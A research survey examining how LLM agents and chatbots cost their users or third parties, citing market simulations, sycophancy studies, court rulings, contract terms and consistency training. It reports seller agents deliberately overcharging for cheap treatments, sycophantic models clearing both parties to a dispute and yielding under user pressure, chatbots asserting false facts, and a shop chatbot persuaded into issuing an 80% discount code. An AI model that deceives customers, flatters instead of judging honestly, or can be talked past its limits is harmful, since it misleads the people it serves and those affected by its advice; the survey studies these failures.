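Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated a market of this kind with four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and solving it is worth 10 to the buyer. A full treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small one. Only the seller can tell which problem the buyer has. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6. The payoffs were imaginary, so again nobody lost real money.

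With no rules, a seller could provide the cheap treatment and charge for the full one. Sellers whose instructions gave no particular objective always planned to do this. When the market lasted only one round, the buyers' agents stayed out of it. Each buyer got 1.6 and each seller got nothing, although honest treatment would have produced an average gain of 6 per trade (10 minus an average cost of 4).

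Making sellers liable for solving the problem brought every buyer back to the market. The sellers' agents still charged for the full treatment after giving the cheap one, and their average price was about 8 for either treatment. A buyer therefore kept about 2, hardly more than by staying out, and the seller kept about 4. Most of the gains from trade that liability restored thus went to the sellers' side. In theory, competition would push the price down to 5, leaving the buyer with 5 and the seller with 1.

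Under the liability rule, nobody paid for a repair that failed, which is the loss a buyer would notice most easily. Buyers could still overpay for a repair that worked, with no way to tell. Because the rule applied to each sale separately, it gave a seller no reason to charge two buyers with the same problem the same price. The rule worked perfectly against failed repairs because the simulation removed the option of leaving a problem unsolved, whereas under actual liability law an injured customer has to discover the fault and prove it.

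Erlei and Meub also let the market run for 16 rounds without liability. Prices fell, and by the fourth round nearly all buyers were taking part, but sellers kept cheating. In some versions, buyers could recognise a seller who had let them down before. This had opposite effects depending on the sellers' instructions. The table gives the total earnings of the four buyers, who would have made about $102 by staying out.

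| Sellers' instructions | Buyers could recognise sellers | Buyers could not |
|---|---|---|
| No particular objective | $184 | $103 |
| Maximise own payoff | $55 | $160 |

In the worst case, the buyers' agents kept trading at a loss even though they had records of their earnings. They looked mainly at how low prices were, not at what sellers could gain by cheating. The agents put little pressure on bad sellers, although a customer might hope that an agent would punish them more reliably than a busy person can.

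Changing the sellers' instructions worked better. Sellers told to maximise the combined payoff of buyer and seller rarely cheated, although over 16 rounds they charged so little that they lost money. The same model can therefore be an honest or a dishonest seller, depending on a sentence written by whoever deploys it. The developer had users on both sides of every sale. Making GPT-5.1 worse at cheating would have helped the buyers at the expense of the sellers, so the developer would have received conflicting complaints from the two groups.

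### Losses without inconsistency

An agent can also cost its principal money by representing that person too well. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, gave a buyer's agent a short description of a customer who wanted wireless headphones. The six customers ranged from a graduate student on a tight budget to a serious audiophile. The descriptions named no prices, but the researchers wrote them to suggest maximum prices between $50 and $500. The buyer's agent talked to a seller's agent for up to four turns, and a third agent then read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. All three agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

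Across the six customers, the estimates rose by about a dollar for every extra dollar the customer was supposed to be willing to pay. They averaged $88 for the student and $510 for the audiophile. In a second condition, where the buyer's agent received only a maximum budget and an instruction to keep it secret, the estimates rose by just 21 cents for each extra dollar, and the estimate for the customer with $500 was $222.

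Hiding who the customer was did not solve the problem, because how the agent shopped still showed what kind of customer it had. When Alavi and Nozari removed every mention of occupation, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations, the estimates still rose by 93 cents per dollar. The student's agent had asked whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the audiophile's had asked about technical details and had not objected to high prices.

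This behaviour is consistent. The agent treats the student and the audiophile differently because they want different things, and it could apply the same rule to both, which is to shop as the customer would. Even if a developer made the agent's preferences fully coherent across tasks, the leak would remain. Suppose a seller normally charges $400 for its best headphones and learns that the audiophile would pay $500. It could ask for $480. The audiophile would pay $80 more than the normal price and still be pleased with the purchase.

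That loss did not occur in the experiment, because the seller's agent worked from a fixed price list and could only offer discounts. The customers were also invented, so the results show that one copy of a model can work out what the researchers meant a description to suggest, which is not quite the same as working out what a real audiophile would pay. All the agents ran on the same model, and a different model on the seller's side might read the clues less well, but a real seller would also have records of past purchases to learn from.

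Alavi and Nozari suggest placing an intermediary between the customer and the seller's agent to turn the personal description into a general request. The student and the audiophile would then look more alike to the seller, so the agent would treat them more uniformly. But it would also have less information for choosing headphones and would therefore serve each of them less well.

### Pressure on developers

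No experiment tested whether any of these losses would lead a developer to change its model. Participants could not switch to another service or ask for a refund, and researchers did not retrain a model in response to bad deals. The agents had no wealth of their own to lose, unlike those in *Economy of Minds*, which could go bankrupt. The experiments therefore measure how much principals might lose, but not what share of the loss would reach the developer. Project Deal also gives some idea of how much principals notice.

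Project Deal suggests that the share could be small. People who saw both models' results gave their deals nearly the same ratings, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. But they were volunteers who worked for the developer, trading mostly inexpensive things with money the company had given them. Someone selling a car through an agent would have more reason to check the price. Anthropic could see the difference between its models because it had the records of all four markets. A developer or deployer can find losses this way even if no customer complains, though it may regard a worse price from a cheaper model as a fair exchange.

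The mock shop offers some indirect evidence about how models change over time. Allouah and colleagues found that newer models made fewer mistakes in following instructions and spotting the cheapest product. Developers correcting errors one task at a time would produce this trend, but so would general progress in capability. A product's position still affected the newer models' choices. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row. The update changed which products customers would get but did not make the choice less dependent on position.

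All the models in the 2025 studies are now several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of the agents people use today. The bargaining results may also apply to only a small part of commerce because, as Practical Ecommerce points out, most online purchases are at fixed prices.

Sellers will eventually adjust fixed prices, however, in response to the agents that customers use. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) studies this response mathematically. In the model, an AI assistant knows what each customer wants and recommends the two products that offer that customer the most value for the price. The customer then chooses between them, but gives too much weight to whichever difference stands out, price or quality.

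Suppose a customer used to buy product A, which was worth $100 to her, for $60 because the only alternative was much worse. The assistant now shows her A beside product B, which is worth $80 to her and costs $42. Competition has cut the price of A to $55, so A is still her best choice and would leave her $45 better off. But A looks expensive next to B, so she buys B and ends up $38 better off, $2 less than when she bought A for $60. The assistant's ranking was accurate and consistent, and she made the final choice herself, so she has no reason to complain to the developer about the lost $2.

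## Whether users punish or reward advice that changes with the asker

Customers who never notice a loss give the developer no reason to correct it. People who ask for advice may even prefer the answers that make a model inconsistent.

Suppose Hana and Ivo book a holiday together. Hana pulls out a week before they leave, and Ivo loses $300 on the booking. Hana asks a model whether she owes him the money, and it tells her that she doesn't. Ivo, a third party in her session, asks the same model as the principal in his own session, and it tells him that she does. Both are pleased with the advice, but at least one of them has been misled, and both now have less reason to give way.

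*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or approve of their actions more than the facts warrant. In the simplest cases, the model agrees with a false statement that anyone can check in a reference book. Hana's case is harder to check because she is asking about her own conduct. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this kind of sycophancy *social sycophancy* and define it as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others.

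### One dispute told from both sides

ELEPHANT is a set of tests for social sycophancy, and one of them closely resembles the case of Hana and Ivo. It starts from 1,591 posts on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had sided with the writer in every post. GPT-4o retold each story from the other party's point of view. The model under test gets each version in a separate request and may output only whether the narrator is at fault. A model that judges the dispute consistently should clear one narrator and blame the other.

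On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B. Size made little difference within the Llama family, where the 70B model's rate was 67%.

Those models are now old, but newer ones behave the same way. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 of the pairs to four newer models through both the companies' consumer apps and their developer interfaces. ChatGPT cleared both sides 24.2 percentage points more often in the app than through the developer interface. DeepSeek did so in 43.0% of pairs in the app and 82.3% through the developer interface. Klem and Peters could not tell which features of the apps caused these gaps, but the gaps suggest that the service built around a model can matter as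 much as the model. Chance explains little of the behaviour, because 91.4% of the pairs got the same classification in all three runs through an app. Reasoning before answering may reduce the behaviour. Alexis Wang, in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found a lower rate in DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers.

A model can clear both narrators without flattering anyone. Each narrator may leave out the facts that look worst for them, and a fair adviser who heard only one account might side with whoever gave it. Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the stories in the third person, as if the user were asking about somebody else. GPT-4o still cleared both parties in 35% of pairs, and Llama 70B in 68%. Much of the contradiction therefore seems to come from the model accepting whichever account it receives, and less from flattering the user. The result is the same for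 Hana and Ivo, who each give their own account and get a favourable verdict.

A low score doesn't mean that a model is consistent either. A model would score zero if it blamed both narrators or refused to answer. One version of Llama 8B that the researchers had trained to be less sycophantic scored zero, but it gave no verdict in most cases.

### Trust and willingness to return

Many of the same researchers tested how people respond to such advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. Some talked to a model that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the others talked to one that disapproved. In another, 804 people imagined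 being the person Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a single reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

The table gives the estimated effect of the endorsing replies compared with the disapproving ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
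| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the model's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

In the remaining experiment, 801 people read the same kinds of reply, and the researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced their view of the dispute about as much as it did for those who thought a person wrote it.

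The other party to the dispute is harmed first. When participants wrote to that person, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view. If Hana gets such a reply, Ivo may get neither his $300 nor an apology. Hana may be harmed later if she loses a friend over it, but the experiments measured people's intentions soon after they had read the advice and did not track their friendships.

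Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem, because the harmful behaviour also brings users back. Their results support part of this. People preferred a model that endorsed them to one that criticised them, so a developer that ranked the two by user ratings would keep the harmful one. But participants only reported their willingness to return after one exchange, and nobody measured how many did return. The experiments also had no neutral version, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. They therefore cannot show whether making a model more sycophantic than commercial models already are would increase its appeal to users.

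### How much agreement users want

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their standing instructions. The ordinary version had no special instructions, the objective one was told to put accuracy before agreement, and the other two were told to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. The researchers tested all four on the paired stories from ELEPHANT and on factual questions where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer.

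| Version | Cleared both sides, of 1,591 pairs | Correct after pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 309 (19.4%) | 81.9% |
| Ordinary | 392 (24.6%) | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 648 (40.7%) | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 998 (62.7%) | 8.7% |

Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, the objective version scored 0.64 points lower than the ordinary one for satisfaction and 0.52 points lower for trust. The scores of the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the ordinary one's.

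Users rated the most accurate version lower but did not rate the extra-sycophantic version higher than the ordinary one. The comparison is loose because participants discussed policy and had no disputes to settle. With about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed small differences. The instruction to be objective did little for consistency, reducing the share of disputes in which the model cleared both sides by only about five percentage points.

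The best evidence that users do not push models towards ever more sycophancy comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,510 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and what a company would earn. Most affected their pay. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one or went straight to the decision.

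The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet compared with no chat, it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. If the amounts people gave in a sharing game had a standard deviation of $1, this would narrow the gap between generous and less generous people by 22 cents. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the gap to widen.

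The likely reason is that the chatbot told people things they had not considered. On questions with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations, and choices converged more when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments. Inconsistent advice can therefore leave both sides better informed, even if each hears more in its own favour. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it gave supporting considerations 77% of the time, and the gap between the two groups was about the same as with no chat.

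People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task, a choice the researchers put into effect for a few of them. These differences are tiny, and the last could easily be chance, but there is no sign of unmet demand for flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models. All of them gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but the imbalance had not grown since 2024.

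These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues because one team compared endorsement with disapproval, and the other compared a chatbot with no chatbot. An ordinary model might make Hana more willing to pay than no advice would, but less willing than a critical model would. The tasks differ too. Someone deciding how much to invest has little pride at stake and wants to get it right, whereas someone describing a quarrel may be looking for support. The sharing game is closer to a quarrel, since a stranger gains or loses by the decision, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral decisions and others. But their participants had not yet acted, so they had no past behavior to defend.

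Together, the three studies suggest that approval rises as a model moves from critical to ordinarily agreeable, then levels off or falls slightly. If so, users' choices would discourage developers from making models much more or much less sycophantic. At the ordinary level of agreeableness, GPT-5.4-mini still cleared both sides in about a quarter of disputes.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Most explanations of sycophancy start from what users like. Developers commonly train models on pairs of answers with the one people prefer marked, so if people prefer agreement, models will learn to agree. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this. Among answers to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred ones and 33% of the rejected ones validated the user's feelings or perspective. But the preferred answers were no more likely to accept the user's account without question, and that unquestioning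 acceptance seems to matter most in the paired test.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They ran three tests of sycophancy on each of three small models whose developers had released copies from every stage. A model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*), and finally learns from preferences. In all nine comparisons, the score before preference training was at least 92% of the score after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the measure taken from ELEPHANT, for example, OLMo 3 scored 52.9% after learning to predict text, 83.9% after fine-tuning and 87.9% after preference training. This measure combines validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing, and leaves out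 the paired stories.

This weakens the view that user ratings are the main cause but does not rule out an indirect effect. Other models, which had already been through preference training, wrote many of the example answers used in fine-tuning. Preferred answers were also more sycophantic than rejected ones for all three models, by a measure based on the models' internal activity. So preferences do push towards sycophancy, even if most of it is in place before preference training. A developer could therefore reduce sycophancy by changing the example answers, without waiting for users' tastes to change.

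Users could also encourage sycophancy without liking agreement at all, according to a mathematical model in Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*. A company advertises how reliable its AI is on some topics and wants users to think it equally reliable on theirs. Measure every answer by its distance from what the user expected. Let T be the AI's honest estimate and r(T) the answer it gives. The company chooses the rule r in advance to minimise

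K(r) + D₀ · E[α(|r(T)|)] + (1/2v) · E[α(|r(T)|) · (r(T) − T)²].

α is the probability that the user checks an answer of that size, E is an average over the estimates the AI might form, and v is the uncertainty that would remain with an AI as reliable as advertised. K(r) measures how much the overall pattern of answers differs from that of such an AI. The second term is the reputation the company loses through checks even if every answer is honest, because a less reliable AI is further from the truth on average. The third is the extra loss when a check exposes a distorted answer.

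Suppose nobody checks the answers, so that only K(r) matters. A more reliable AI has better evidence and so departs further from what users expect. If the more reliable AI's estimates have a variance of 0.9 and the actual AI's have a variance of 0.5, the company can imitate the more reliable AI by multiplying every departure by √(0.9/0.5), or about 1.34. The actual AI then exaggerates, which is the opposite of sycophancy. If users check all answers equally often, the best rule still exaggerates, though by less. But if they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, surprising answers become riskier to give, and the best rule moves some answers towards what the user already believed.

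On this account, Hana gets a welcome answer because she would check an unwelcome one more carefully. Users need not enjoy agreement for this to happen, but the pressure still comes from users who each judge only their own answers. The theory fits factual questions better than quarrels because it assumes that checking reveals the truth, and Hana cannot look up whether she behaved badly. Cheng and Reshidi do not test it on real users. If they are right, users could weaken the incentive by checking expected answers as carefully as unexpected ones.

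### What a rating can register

A developer that relies on ratings can end up preferring the inconsistent model even if every user rates honestly. Suppose a consistent model agrees with only one of Hana and Ivo, while an inconsistent one agrees with both. In the live chats, people rated endorsing advice 0.46 points higher than disapproving advice. If the same holds here, the consistent model's rating is 0.46 points lower from the person it disagrees with and 0.23 points lower on average. When the developer adds up its losses task by task, Hana's task shows only that she was satisfied and doesn't include Ivo's missing $300.

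Collecting more ratings would not reveal a contradiction between two answers, because each rating covers only one. Even people who can compare results may miss a difference, as the nearly identical fairness ratings in Project Deal showed. The developer may have records of both conversations, but it would have to recognise that two users are describing the same quarrel. A paired test like ELEPHANT's is much easier to run and needs no users.

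A developer that acts on such a test may have to accept lower ratings, though perhaps not as low as those of the objective version. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. Developers sometimes act against sycophancy, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

Hana and Ivo could expose the contradiction by showing each other their answers. If enough users did this and complained, the developer would have a reason to make the answers agree. It could train the model to judge the dispute on its merits or, more easily, train it never to say who owes what. The second approach would make the model consistent but leave Hana and Ivo to settle the $300 without its help.

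## What courts, contracts and developers' corrections show

Hana and Ivo could expose a contradiction by comparing their answers, while Jake Moffatt found one between two parts of Air Canada's website and got some money back. In November 2022, Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the site's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of getting their ticket, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page on the same site where the airline stated that it did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

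In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another.

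Moffatt asked the chatbot the question and so was its principal, although it also represented the airline. The principal therefore bore the loss first, and the airline, as deployer, had to compensate Moffatt. The tribunal did not order any change to the chatbot. A year earlier, when Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot, an employee had admitted the wording was misleading and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

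Such an update would correct the answers on one topic. The airline could also have removed the contradiction by changing the webpage and accepting late claims. Moffatt won because the chatbot's answer was wrong and it was reasonable to rely on it. The contradiction helped prove the error, but Moffatt's case would have been at least as strong if the webpage had contained the same mistake and the airline had still refused to pay.

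Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regrets that the tribunal learned so little about the chatbot. The airline might have defended itself by explaining how it had trained and tested the system. In a later update, Sookman cites a report that the chatbot did not use AI. If the report is right, the case confirms an old rule that companies are responsible for their automated tools and is only indirect evidence of how courts will treat language models.

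### Three cases about AI models

A German case from 2026 concerns the AI chatbot of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company that belongs to the business of two doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and has published the judgment. According to the judgment, the chatbot answered three similar questions about the doctors' qualifications in April 2025, calling them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, then in aesthetic treatments. Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist. The company's website had never described them as specialists.

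In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to pay the association €260 for its warning letter and to stop making these claims, or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The order is against the doctors' company, although DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the doctors themselves as liable. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the order was not yet final in June, and the company could still appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

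The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it from accurate web pages, and that people know such systems make mistakes. The court replied that the company had enough control to be responsible, and pointed to how easily the company had solved the problem. After the warning letter, the company switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that removed the word from the chatbot's answers.

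This correction blocks one word and doesn't change the model's weights. It may also block true statements, because the company had advertised that some of its other doctors were specialists. A chatbot that can't use the word won't contradict itself about anyone's title, just as a model that never judges quarrels won't tell both sides they were not at fault.

The questions in this case were neutral, so the court did not decide whether a company is also responsible for false statements that a user provokes with a leading question. The ruling therefore does not address much sycophantic behavior.

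Two weeks later, a court in Munich ruled on a case in which third parties bore the loss. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) describes the written reasons. In January 2026, people who searched for a publisher's name with the German word for a scam got an AI Overview, the summary Google shows with its search results. The overview linked two related publishing companies to firms that trap people in subscriptions. None of the sources it cited made that connection.

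Someone who asked whether the publisher was a fraud and got a clear yes had no reason to complain. The publishers could discover the problem by running the same search themselves. Ivo has no such way to find out what a model told Hana in a private session.

German courts had long held search engines liable for other people's content only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the Munich court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because Google's system composed them and Google controlled it. Google was both developer and deployer, so nobody else shared the blame. Google must pay 80% of the court costs and faces fines of up to €250,000 if it repeats the banned statements. The ruling is preliminary, and Google intends to challenge it, according to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its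 AI tells users, court rules* (2026).

The court's order covers particular statements about two companies, but its reasoning suggests a much broader correction. The court observed that Google could check an overview against the sources cited in it. Google could run that check on every search, but two overviews that drew on different pages could still contradict each other and both pass, because the check compares each answer only with its own sources.

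Google also argued that a revision of its system had already removed the false texts. The argument failed because the court thought they might return and Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did. Aesthetify lost on the same point after correcting its chatbot. German law thus gives a company reason to worry that a specific sentence will return, whatever it does to the rest of the model's behaviour.

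A court in China was more lenient toward the developer. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reports a December 2025 ruling by the Hangzhou Internet Court. A user named Liang had asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

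The court held that an AI system cannot make a binding promise of its own, and that this one had not made a promise on the developer's behalf. It also held that a developer like this one is liable only if it is at fault. The developer had warned users about errors and used the industry's standard methods to improve accuracy, and Liang had shown no actual loss. The difference from the Air Canada case makes some sense, because an airline can be expected to know its own refund policy, but nobody can check every answer from a chatbot that people ask about everything.

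The Chinese court required the service to be about as reliable as the market average. If every model on sale gives different answers to customers with the same wishes, a developer whose model also does this may have met its duty. Like competition, this duty does not remove a fault that every model shares.

### Losses that do not become cases

Moffatt had a screenshot of the wrong answer, a webpage with the right one and a quoted price of about C$380 for each reduced fare, but recovering the money still took 15 months. The award was also C$20 too low on the tribunal's own figures. The tribunal totalled the two full fares at C$1,630.36 instead of C$1,640.36, and the reduced outward fare with charges and tax at C$474.23 instead of C$464.23.

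Most people who lose money through an agent's inconsistency will have much less evidence. A guest who would have been happier at another hotel has no screenshot to show what the agent could have booked instead. Unlike the liability rule in the simulated repair market, courts can compensate a loss only if someone notices it, thinks it worth pursuing and proves it. The lack of lawsuits over small differences between customers is therefore not evidence that the differences are harmless.

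An association that can sue without a victim avoids part of this problem. Verbraucherzentrale NRW did not have to find a patient who had booked a treatment because of the false titles. A similar group could send an agent the same request from many accounts and compare the results. But Verbraucherzentrale NRW's claim in Hamm depended on false statements. Dora's agent could sell her ticket for $40 and Emil's agent could pay $60 for the same kind of ticket without either agent saying anything false.

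None of these four cases was decided by a difference between what two customers got. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* retells a Reddit post about a closer example, which never reached a court. A small British shop's chatbot produced a code for an 80% discount after a customer spent an hour persuading it. The customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, and the shop cancelled it and returned the deposit. If the story is true, a customer who gave up after asking once would have paid five times the discounted price for the same goods.

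Hinojosa argues that businesses should generally have to honor what their chatbots promise. Under that rule, the shop would have borne the loss and noticed it at once. It could then have easily fixed the problem by stopping the chatbot from issuing codes, without making it any more consistent in general.

### Contracts, statutes and insurance

Courts decide few cases, so contracts mostly determine who pays. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026, version of 13 November) make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including purchases. Users must give suitable instructions, set limits, monitor their accounts and report errors promptly to their bank or payment provider. A user who follows these terms after a bad purchase may never complain to the developer, the only party that can retrain the model.

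Deployers can also recover little from the developer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer, usually a business, must judge whether the model's outputs suit its purpose and must tell its own users to check factual claims. Anthropic promises to cover third-party claims that the service or its outputs infringe intellectual property, subject to exceptions. Beyond that, it excludes lost profits and other indirect losses and limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI also covers intellectual-property claims for its business customers, but not for services still in testing. As of May 2026, its business terms limited liability to about a year's fees, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks contracts.

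Suppose a travel company pays a developer $20,000 a year and has to refund its customers $100,000 because of the model's bad bookings. Even if it could show that the developer had broken the contract, it could recover at most $20,000, or 20% of its loss. If the refunds came to $1 million, the limit would still be $20,000, so the developer would bear at most 2% of the loss through such a claim. The developer may also lose the travel company as a customer, which could matter more than any claim if the account is large.

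Some clauses also make it harder to connect losses across tasks. Anthropic's terms require arbitration and rule out class actions, in which many people with small losses combine their claims. The terms also treat what commercial customers and their users send and receive as confidential, and bar Anthropic from training models on it. This protects Ana's privacy and suits the travel company, but it means the developer cannot train the model on the conflicting bookings for Ana, Ben and Cleo. It has to find the conflict through its own tests or wait for the travel company to report it.

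Legislators have mostly dealt with harm and the defenses against liability for it. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others were partly at fault, as DLA Piper notes. The law would have ruled out Aesthetify's main argument, but it creates no new right to sue, and a customer must still show harm.

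The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for some kinds of harm. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whereas the Hangzhou court called the chatbot in its case a service. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the developer was careless, and a company cannot use a contract to escape liability. But the directive covers only death, injury, harm to property and loss of data. Someone whose health suffers because a model gave inconsistent advice about a drug might have a claim, but someone who paid $20 too much for a ticket would not, because purely financial losses are excluded.

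An insurer could in principle add up the losses. If it covered a thousand deployers of the same model, it would pay for the same mistake repeatedly, and could charge higher premiums for models that make it. But some insurers are withdrawing from this role. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies often cover defamation, so the exclusions matter most for claims like the Munich publishers' and make little difference to an overpriced hotel room, which the policies would be unlikely to cover anyway.

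### Corrections that reach every user

The corrections that followed these complaints were narrow, but developers have made much broader ones without a court order. The best-known is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. People soon posted examples of the model praising bad ideas and endorsing users' doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

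OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had made several changes at once, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought these changes had together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests and trials with a small share of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy among those it used to decide on releases, and it released the update.

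The users who got bad advice were harmed first, and nobody compensated them. Users showed each other their answers on a large scale, as Hana and Ivo could do in private. This embarrassed OpenAI publicly and put pressure on it without anyone having to prove a loss. The correction changed how the model treated everyone, whatever they had asked. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat such problems as reasons to hold back a model.

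This shows that pressure can quickly change a model's conduct across tasks. It is weaker evidence about consistency, because people objected to the flattery and not to the model giving different users contradictory answers. Restoring the earlier version also only returned sycophancy to its earlier level.

*Consistency training* aims at the contradictions more directly. Chua, Rees and colleagues described one method in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). Let x be a plain question, and x′ the same question with an irrelevant cue added, such as the user's guess at the answer. The researchers first record the model's own response y to the plain question. They then train the model to give that response to the altered question as well, by reducing

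−log p(y | x′),

where p(y | x′) is the probability the model gives to y when the cue is present. The quantity is zero when the model is certain to respond as it did without the cue, and grows as that response becomes less likely.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way against one kind of cue. Biased reasoning in response to that cue fell by 86% on new tasks, and biased reasoning in response to kinds of cue not used in training fell by an average of 37%. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues compared this method with one that trains the model's internal activity to be the same with and without the cue. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally well.

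A developer that uses either method counts disagreement between answers in its own calculation, which separate complaints would not make it do. The travel company's customers could benefit if the training taught the model to ignore the order in which hotels are listed. But the method copies the model's plain answer, even if that answer is bad. If the model would swap Cleo's $10 item for a $4 one without any distraction in the request, training would make it do so however the request was worded.

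The training can also leave a cycle in place, because it compares a model's answers to different versions of one question, and a cycle shows only in the answers to three different questions.

### Preferences or visible behaviour

Aesthetify's filter changed only what customers saw, whereas consistency training changes the model's weights. The model also improved on cues that were not in its training, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of approved answers. Matching the internal activity goes further, because it affects the processing that leads to an answer.

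This does not show that the model's preferences became coherent. A model could learn to disregard the user's guess whatever its ranking of hotels, or without having one. Stronger evidence would come from training a model on its choices between some pairs of options and finding that its choices between other pairs became consistent as well. Neither team tested this. They wanted to stop models from being swayed by irrelevant cues, and whether the model has a ranking does not matter for that purpose.

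Developers publish what they want to stay the same across users. In its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, OpenAI asks that the facts in an answer not depend on how the user phrases the question, and that the model not change its position just to agree. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to adapt its tone to the setting while keeping the same underlying values, as an actor does between roles.

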